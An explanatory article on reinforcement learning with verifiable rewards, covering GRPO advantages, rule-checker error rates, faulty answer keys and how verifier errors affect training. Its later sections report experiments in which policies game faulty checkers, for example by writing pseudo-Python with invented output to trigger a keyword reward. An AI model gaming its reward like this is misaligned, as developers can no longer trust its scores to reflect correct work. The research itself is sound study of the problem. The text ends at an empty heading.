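# Verifiable correctness rewards on closed-form questions, and their limits in open-ended generation

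## Training language models with rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) now rely on RLVR. The method suits closed-form questions, whose answers come from a small fixed set, such as yes or no, or have one short agreed form, such as a number. It is much less clear what RLVR can do for open-ended tasks, such as writing essays, advice and stories, which have many acceptable answers and no single one to compare a response with.

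### From samples to updates

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses of varying quality, and reinforcement learning uses these differences to train the model. The model being trained is called the policy because it determines which action (here, which token) follows in each situation. The reward is the number assigned to a finished response.

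In each round of training, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward function scores them. For each response, the algorithm computes how the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the score is good and in the opposite direction if it is poor. The next round begins with the slightly changed policy.

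Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write example responses, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes first, in which the model learns to imitate them. However, it can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces at least occasionally. It also depends on the score: if the wrong responses score higher, training makes those more likely just as efficiently.

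### Scores learned from human comparisons

For many tasks, people can recognize a good result but can't write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a training method for such tasks and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

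A network of this kind is a reward model. It assigns each response a number $r$, and training fits the numbers to the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. A one-point lead in reward means a person should prefer that response about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means about 95%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 4 is meaningless without another response's score to compare it with.

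Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, which were used to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers trained the language model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

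The reward in RLHF is an estimate of human opinion. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time, so much of their apparent error was probably disagreement among people. A policy trained for a long time also tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

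### Scores from a check

The name RLVR comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, which documents a family of openly published models. They kept the objective of RLHF, KL penalty included, and put a verification function where the reward model had been:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if response } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

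They set $\alpha$ to 10. Their training set held 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems with a stored answer, and the rest were ordinary requests with an added constraint that a program could test. They described RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods for improving a model's reasoning with its own correct solutions, and cited previous work that had used the same approach for mathematics alone. Their contribution was to make it a regular stage in training a general model.

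In one experiment, they added a reward model's score to the check, but the results were noisier and worse than with the check alone. The gains were also mostly narrow. On their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the MATH benchmark score from 59.9 to 67.3, while the average over all benchmarks rose by about one point.

RLVR became widely known a few weeks later through the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no demonstrations in between. Its reward had two parts, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.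 DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs, and retraining them takes a lot of computation.

R1-Zero's successor, R1, is known for verifiable rewards, but the researchers brought back reward models to train it on general requests. They trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, which an earlier DeepSeek model judged in place of people. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because R1 learned to exploit them when they were used for longer. Later developers have continued to use both kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from reinforcement learning with non-verifiable ones, and for written reports it uses a language model that grades against a rubric, a list of criteria.

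### From closed to open answers

Questions do not fall neatly into a checkable and an uncheckable kind. The examples below run from the most closed to the most open.

| Form of the answer | Example | What marking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is 391 a prime number? | The stored answer, "no" |
| Option letter | Which planet has the shortest year: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury or (C) Mars? | The stored letter, B |
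| Number | How many primes are there below 30? | The stored number, 10, and a rule that also accepts "ten" |
| Short phrase | Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War? | A stored phrase and some way to recognize its variants, such as "Peace of Westphalia" and "the Westphalian treaties" |
| Proof | Show that there are infinitely many primes. | A check of every step |
| Report | Compare ways for a mid-sized city to pay for a tram line. | A judgment of accuracy, coverage and reasoning |
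| Story | A bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. | A reader's judgment |

The story is adapted from a sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper. Further down the table, more answers are acceptable, and comparing a response with one stored answer captures less of what makes it good. These two changes usually go together, but the proof row is an exception. A theorem can have any number of valid proofs, yet if the policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step without a stored proof. This check certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which, as Gupta and Joshi point out, may fail to express the intended problem. A program can likewise check computer code by running it against tests. Other tasks are only partly checkable. For the constrained requests in *Tülu 3*, a program could confirm that a text met its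 constraint, but the quality of the text went ungraded.

A developer can respond to this range by training only on the tasks that are easiest to verify. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a small classifier that sorts financial questions by whether a compact program could reliably mark the answer. Calculations and multiple-choice questions pass, and open-ended analysis does not. The paper's rationale is that a precise reward on fewer tasks is better than a noisy one that gives credit for similar style instead of correctness. This is sensible, but it leaves out a lot of what people use these models for. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of customer prompts, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, against about 18% for classification and question answering. That sample predates ChatGPT and today's mix is surely different, though it would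 have to be very different for the open-ended share to become negligible. Writing is at the far end of the range, and Kyars calls it "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a textbook on the method.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A raw score is not enough to determine whether the algorithm should make a response more or less likely. A reward of 1 provides no information if the policy always gets the question right, but a good deal if it nearly always gets it wrong. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train both Ouyang and colleagues' model and *Tülu 3*, gets its baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards.

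*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of that group is the baseline. For an answer with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the mean. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$ = 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update only shifts probability between kinds of answer. The policy becomes, as *Reinforcement Learning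 from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others".

An answer's advantage depends on how rare success is. If one of eight answers is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a careful derivation.

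Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so a reward of 10 for a right answer would give the same result as a reward of 1. This is harmless when answers are marked right or wrong. But a learned reward model might score eight nearly equal essays within a hundredth of a point of one another, and the division would make those gaps, which may be pure noise, as large as the gaps between essays with very different scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example above.

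When all the answers in a group score the same, the formula yields nothing. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and every answer sits exactly on it; if all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the same holds. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Each advantage is zero, so the question has no effect on the policy's weights, although the checker has done its job perfectly and the developer has paid for eight answers. If the policy gets a question right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is

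$$1 - (1 - p)^N - p^N$$

as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. For eight answers and a success rate of 25%, that is 90%. At a success rate of 1% it falls to 8%, and at 99% it is the same 8%. Larger groups help: with 64 answers per question, the number used for *DeepSeekMath*, a 1% success rate gives a mixed group 47% of the time. GRPO thus learns mainly from questions that the policy sometimes gets right, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum.

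He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that 28 to 45% of groups were wasted because every response received the same reward. Across 245 training configurations, those with a high share of such groups early on tended to have low final accuracy. As the policy improves, more of the ties come from questions that have become too easy. *DAPO* (2025) proposes a crude remedy: keep sampling questions and discard those with uniform results until the batch is full. This takes more sampling, but the policy in that experiment reached the same performance sooner. Ties occur largely because answers are marked only right or wrong. A reward model with a continuous scale almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so it nearly always produces an update,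 though not necessarily a good one.

GRPO does not need a checkable answer. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, *Tülu 3* paired verifiable rewards with PPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* made the combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards standard. GRPO could also use scores for reports or stories, but a dependable score for writing is hard to construct, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the method's open problems. The successes of RLVR therefore leave open which of its benefits depend on a program being able to check the answer, and which remain when many different answers are acceptable.

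## How a closed answer is checked by a program

The planet question in the table above is "Which has the shortest year, (A) Venus, (B) Mercury or (C) Mars?" The training set stores the question with its reference answer, B. The developer adds an instruction to put the answer in a fixed place, for instance on a last line that begins with "Answer:". The policy then writes its response, which may run to several hundred words about orbits, and ends it with "Answer: b".

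A rule checker, a verifier that is a fixed program, now marks the response. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for the company's training software, describes the usual steps. The program first extracts the answer by searching for the word "answer", a colon and a single letter, and finds "b". It then normalizes the answer, which means removing differences that don't matter, by changing "b" to "B". Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer. They match, so the reward is 1, whereas A or C would have received 0.

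### When there is no answer to extract

If the search finds nothing, the reward is also 0. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, describe the usual treatment: the extracted answer is then empty, and an empty answer matches no reference. This happens when the policy reaches its length limit in the middle of its reasoning, but it can also happen for much pettier reasons. The short sample program that NVIDIA prints for multiple-choice questions accepts "Answer: B" but finds no letter in "Answer: (B)", because a bracket stands where the letter should be. "Answer: Mercury" fails too. "Answer: I think it is Mercury" yields the letter I, which the program discards because I is not one of the options. "Answer: a small planet, Mercury" yields the letter A, so the program treats the response as a vote for Venus. (NVIDIA's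 full version copes with more styles than the sample.)

A response may also contain more than one answer, as when a policy that reasons at length writes "Answer: A", notices a mistake and ends with "Answer: B". NVIDIA recommends using the last marker so that intermediate reasoning doesn't count, although its multiple-choice sample takes the first. In mathematics, developers usually ask for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around an expression. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

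A missing answer and a wrong answer both receive a reward of 0, so the training algorithm treats them the same. A developer can still distinguish them if the program logs the two cases separately, as NVIDIA's template does.

### Why letters and yes/no are the easiest case

Once extracted, a multiple-choice letter is about the easiest answer to mark. The set of possible answers is finite and known in advance, so the program can reject anything else. It can also require an exact match, because B has no synonyms, units or decimal places. Yes-or-no answers work the same way, apart from a few variants such as "Yes." that a developer can quickly list. Schumann and Riezler used multiple-choice questions in their experiments partly to keep ambiguous matching from affecting the results.

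The comparison also has no learned parameters. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, as DeepSeek saw in its long runs, but letter matching has no such mistakes to exploit. For the planet question, only an extracted B earns a reward, however the response is worded. The policy can still guess B by luck, and careless extraction code can still leave a loophole, but neither problem is in the comparison itself.

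### Numbers and short phrases

The same number can be written in different ways. If the reference answer is "0.5" and the policy writes "1/2", comparing characters marks a correct answer wrong. The program can convert both to decimals before comparing them, but it needs a parser that handles fractions, because Python's standard conversion function raises an error on "1/2". Recognizing that x(x + 1) and x² + x are equivalent requires symbolic mathematics software. NVIDIA advises a time limit on symbolic simplification, because some expressions take extremely long.

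Decimals also need a tolerance for rounding. NVIDIA's sample accepts an answer within about one part in a million of the reference. MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models compute medical scores from patient notes, accepts numbers within 5%. A tolerance that scales with the size of the number can also accept wrong whole numbers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checker configurations, one of which allowed a deviation of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upward. An error that small doesn't matter for a length in metres, but it makes a count wrong. If there are 10,000 ways to seat guests at a table, this checker still gives the full reward to an answer of 10,001.

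Two correct short phrases may have almost no characters in common. "Thiamine" and "vitamin B1" name the same substance, but no spelling rule can match them, so the program accepts both only if someone has stored both. The usual cleanup for text makes everything lowercase and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". This matches "Vitamin B-1." with "vitamin B1", but it also turns "1.5" into "15" and reduces "vitamin A" to "vitamin", because the A looks like an article. NVIDIA recommends lists of accepted aliases that people can review, and warns against replacing synonyms automatically, which can make different answers equal. Lists work well for vitamins but soon become impractical for phrases that people can word in dozens of ways, and developers may then turn to a language model to do the comparison.

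### How often rule checkers are wrong

A checker can reward an incorrect response, which is a false positive, or withhold the reward from a correct one, which is a false negative. Researchers usually report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three popular checkers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide whether each response agreed with the reference answer. GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. For responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, every checker had a precision of at least 0.99 on all four sets. Recall was lower, and it fell sharply on a fifth set, which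 covers general science and fields such as finance:

| Rule checker | Method | Recall, mathematics (average) | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | Mainly string matching | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Also interprets LaTeX | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | Also interprets LaTeX | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

An answer that these programs accept almost certainly matches the reference, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science. In one case, a checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. In another, a checker rejected the policy's answer of n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 because the reference gave the same quantity as the binomial coefficient for choosing 4 things out of n.

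Recall was also lower for the stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only strong models solve, because their answers take more complicated forms. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are far stronger, so the problem may well have grown, though developers have kept revising the checkers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box but that the Prime Verifier, another common rule checker, had marked wrong. Two language models marked these responses again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of those found one error. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in either the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality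 in the other.

The figure of 38.5% is compatible with a recall of around 0.9 because it is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although Xu and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a share of all responses. Suppose that a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, and that the checker has a recall of 0.86 and makes no false positives. It rejects the 200 wrong answers and 112 of the right ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistaken. This share grows as the policy improves, even if recall stays the same. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses for each of more than 250,000 problems, so their 87,000 false negatives are less than a tenth of all responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate on 500 problems from MATH, where a rule checker made 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

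Whether a checker accepts a correct answer also depends heavily on its settings. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as by adding a period or a line break. A perfect checker would accept every rewrite, but the four configurations in the audit accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2%. The two lowest figures come from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify (listed in the table above), which disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. Under the library's default setting, 93% of the failures involved whitespace and punctuation, which should be much easier to fix than the LaTeX parsing that earlier work had blamed.

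Xin's rates are not estimates of what happens in training, because about half of the test cases for Math-Verify's default setting were changes to whitespace and punctuation, and real policies surely don't vary their answers in those proportions. Math-Verify did much better on the real responses that Huang and colleagues collected. The disagreement between settings is more worrying, because two teams that both report using Math-Verify may be training on noticeably different rewards.

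The configuration that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites produced no verdict on the other 12.7%, so it never rejected a rewrite that it could process. In training, a developer would probably score a failed check as 0, like a wrong answer, but fixing these failures requires a better parser, not a looser definition of equality. The reference answer can also cause parsing problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a comparison of several mathematics checkers made before training and warns that parsing a stored answer directly can alter the expression.

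### Wrong answer keys

These error rates are all measured against the reference answer, which may itself be wrong. A precision of 0.99 means that 99% of the accepted responses agreed with the reference answer, so the share that is actually correct may be different.

MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, has a question about which biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, could affect a population's growth rate. The stored answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, but as *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out, the correct option is a sudden reduction in animal food. A program that checks for an exact letter match rewards a policy for picking the ozone layer and gives it nothing for picking the food supply, so a single wrong key produces both false positives and false negatives. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an estimate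 that about 6.7% of MMLU's stored answers are wrong, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

Specialized datasets can have much higher error rates. For MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from patient notes, and scripts then computed the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had a newer model recompute the answers several times without seeing the originals. They concluded that at least 27% of the test set's answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Physicians then worked through 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed most, and agreed with the original answer in 20% of them and the recomputed one in 74%. Because these were the most disputed cases, the 20% is a poor guide to the accuracy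 of the whole dataset, but the result does suggest that the new answers are usually better where the two conflict. A policy trained on the new answers also scored 13.5 percentage points higher on physician-labelled cases than one trained on the originals.

People make such mistakes too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). Earlier researchers had assembled mathematics problems with deliberately wrong answers to see what a policy learns from bad data. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of these "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not detect that an answer was equivalent to the key.

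Bad answer keys also spread from one dataset to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks and traced some of their errors to mistakes copied unchanged from older datasets. RLVR training data seems exposed to the same problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million training questions and found that nearly all came from 20 original sources. A mistake in one of those sources can therefore appear in many datasets that look independent.

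### Everything outside the extracted answer

Even with a perfect key and a perfect comparison, the program checks only a small part of the response. Three responses to the planet question could all end with "Answer: B". One explains that planets closer to the Sun have shorter orbits and move faster. Another argues that Mercury is the largest planet and therefore the fastest. The third calls the user an idiot. All three get a reward of 1, because the program doesn't evaluate the reasoning, the tone or the truth of other statements in the response.

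Whether a right letter reached through faulty reasoning counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted. Schumann and Riezler treat it as a false positive. The precision figures in the table above do not, because they measure only agreement with the reference answer. Someone who only needs to know the planet loses little from faulty reasoning, but someone who wanted the explanation gets one that the reward did not directly check. An essay has no small part that a program could extract and check in place of the whole.

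### Policies learn the format

The reward also depends on where and how the response presents the answer. Suppose that a policy gets a question right in all eight responses of a GRPO group but puts the answer in the required box in only four. Those four receive 1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The box is the only systematic difference between the two sets, so the update teaches the policy to use it. The answer check alone can therefore teach a format. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a separate reward for correct formatting, but Xu and colleagues trained their policies without one.

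Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this adaptation by building faults into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty version rejected correct answers if the response used the LaTeX symbol that opens a displayed formula. Policies trained with a sound checker often use this symbol, but the policy trained with the faulty one stopped using it. It eventually became about as accurate as with a sound checker, though it took longer. Another version rejected correct answers in English. Gupta and Joshi recount that the policy began to answer in Chinese, which the task didn't call for but the checker accepted.

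This makes it hard to tell how much of a higher score reflects better mathematics. Zhu and Kang isolated the effect of formatting by giving a 7-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for any response that contained a box, whatever was in it. This model did about as well as, or somewhat better than, one trained entirely on wrong reference answers. The model trained on wrong answers was 9 points less accurate on MATH problems than one trained on correct answers, but it still beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt per problem. Some of the improvement credited to verifiable rewards may therefore come from learning to put answers where the program can find them. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a model trained on a format reward for comparison.

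## How errors in the reward affect stability and reward hacking

Training makes a policy better at earning the reward, whether or not the verifier is right. If wrong answers pass whenever they contain a certain word, the policy can raise its score by using that word more often. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the policy gets no better at what the designer wanted. Some verifier errors lead to reward hacking quickly and others only slow training, and the overall error rate poorly predicts which will happen.

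### Why developers distrust learned rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for too long. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its preferences, and then optimized policies against the proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, so further training was making the responses worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as this later stage, in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

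The gold score follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for instance, the best policy is at a KL divergence of about 20, and at 148 the policy is no better than before training. The same curve fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

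In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they overoptimized about as much as smaller ones.

This danger led DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1*, to use rules on reasoning tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that DeepSeek could bring back preference rewards at the end only because the policy's reasoning skills were already solid. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists clean rewards in mathematics and code, without the reward hacking of RLHF, among the reasons reinforcement learning now works. Gupta and Joshi quote one paper that calls exact matching unhackable and another survey that says a policy cannot trick a compiler. However, rule checkers do make errors, mostly by rejecting correct answers,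 and the effect of those errors on training needs separate analysis.

### A formula for random errors

Let $f$ be the probability that a verifier rewards a wrong answer, and $m$ the probability that it misses a right one. With rewards of 0 and 1, a right answer earns $1 - m$ on average and a wrong answer earns $f$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. If $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so $J = 0.7$. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, one that flips a coin has $J = 0$, and one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

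GRPO measures rewards against the group's average, so only this gap between right and wrong answers matters. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ makes the expected difference in advantage $J/s$. In the earlier example, where the policy gets a question right 25% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a difference of 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31. With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.447, so the difference falls to 0.7/0.447 = 1.57 (ignoring the randomness of small groups). The update still favors right answers, but about two-thirds as strongly as with a perfect verifier.

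Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about whole training runs. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. A smaller positive $J$ only slows the rise. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

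The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty, and measured pass@1, the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved in one attempt.

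| $J$ | Wrong programs rewarded ($f$) | Right programs rejected ($m$) | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model scored about 12.8%, so the three regimes match the formula's predictions. A policy can still learn from a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs. At −0.1 the score falls, even though that verifier is only slightly worse than random guessing.

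The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the policy with $J = 0.7$ was still 2.2 points behind, and nobody knows whether it would have caught up. The theory also assumes no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues themselves predict that with a penalty, accuracy would settle at a level that depends on $J$, so more training would not close the whole gap. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, though the training setup may account for part of that.

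The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that $J$ doesn't fully determine the outcome either, since false positives did more damage than false negatives. This fits the division by $s$. When most programs are wrong, a verifier without false positives rarely gives a reward, so the standard deviation is small and each reward counts for more. The theory predicts the reverse once the policy is nearly always right, so this ordering may not last.

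Ordinary verifiers have a $J$ well above zero. The rule checker that had a 10.4% false negative rate and no false positives on 500 MATH problems has a $J$ of 0.90. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a verifier on the same benchmark had a 33.6% false positive rate and a 16.2% false negative rate, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. If all errors were random, both would be accurate enough to train on, though training would be slower with the second.

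### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so the policy can't change $f$ or $m$ during training. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the question or response, such as a keyword. If the policy can produce that property, $f$ can rise from almost 0 to almost 1.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two in their experiments with a faulty checker for decimal sums. The task is useful because a program can compute the true answer, so the researchers could follow real accuracy alongside the faulty reward. They trained two models for up to 500 steps and then tested them on new sums:

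| Reward during training | Pass@1, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@1, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No faults | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
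| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3's score by about 3 points, but training with one that accepted any response containing the word "python" destroyed the model's ability to add. The $J$ formula rules out this second result, because the verifier never rejects a right answer, so $m = 0$ and $J = 1 - f$, which cannot fall below zero. The formula fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward.

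The two keywords had different effects because the policy worked them into its responses differently. For "python", it replaced the normal solution with something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, because nothing was running the code. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 it gave −33.054 (the answer is 79.637). Early in training, when an ordinary solution was right about one time in five, these responses earned the full reward every time, so the policy learned to write them instead of step-by-step arithmetic. "Certainly" is a natural way to begin a correct solution, and the policy learned to start with it and still do the sum. But soon nearly every response earned a reward, so all the advantages in a group were zero and learning stopped with many sums still wrong.

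Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, led the policy to repeat the prompt many times, and true accuracy ended at 2%. "To the result" is also common but tends to appear in correct solutions, and accuracy with this trigger leveled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer and had a negative conditional advantage. The policy stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy, about what it would have reached with a sound verifier.

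This makes the damage hard to predict from an audit before training. When the reward accepted near-misses on only one side of the true answer, half the original range, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but final accuracy was lower, apparently because the policy had learned to overshoot or undershoot. The loophole that rewarded writing "python" did not affect an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word. A loophole also has to earn the reward reliably. When "python" earned it only half the time, the policy did not exploit the loophole, probably because doing the arithmetic correctly soon earned more reward.

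A developer who has an accurate but expensive verifier can use it for only some training steps. In these experiments, using it on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that had leveled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. These are artificial faults in a simple task, and real verifiers are likely to have several at once. Still, the pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model and under two other training algorithms.

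### Whether an imperfect verifier is good enough

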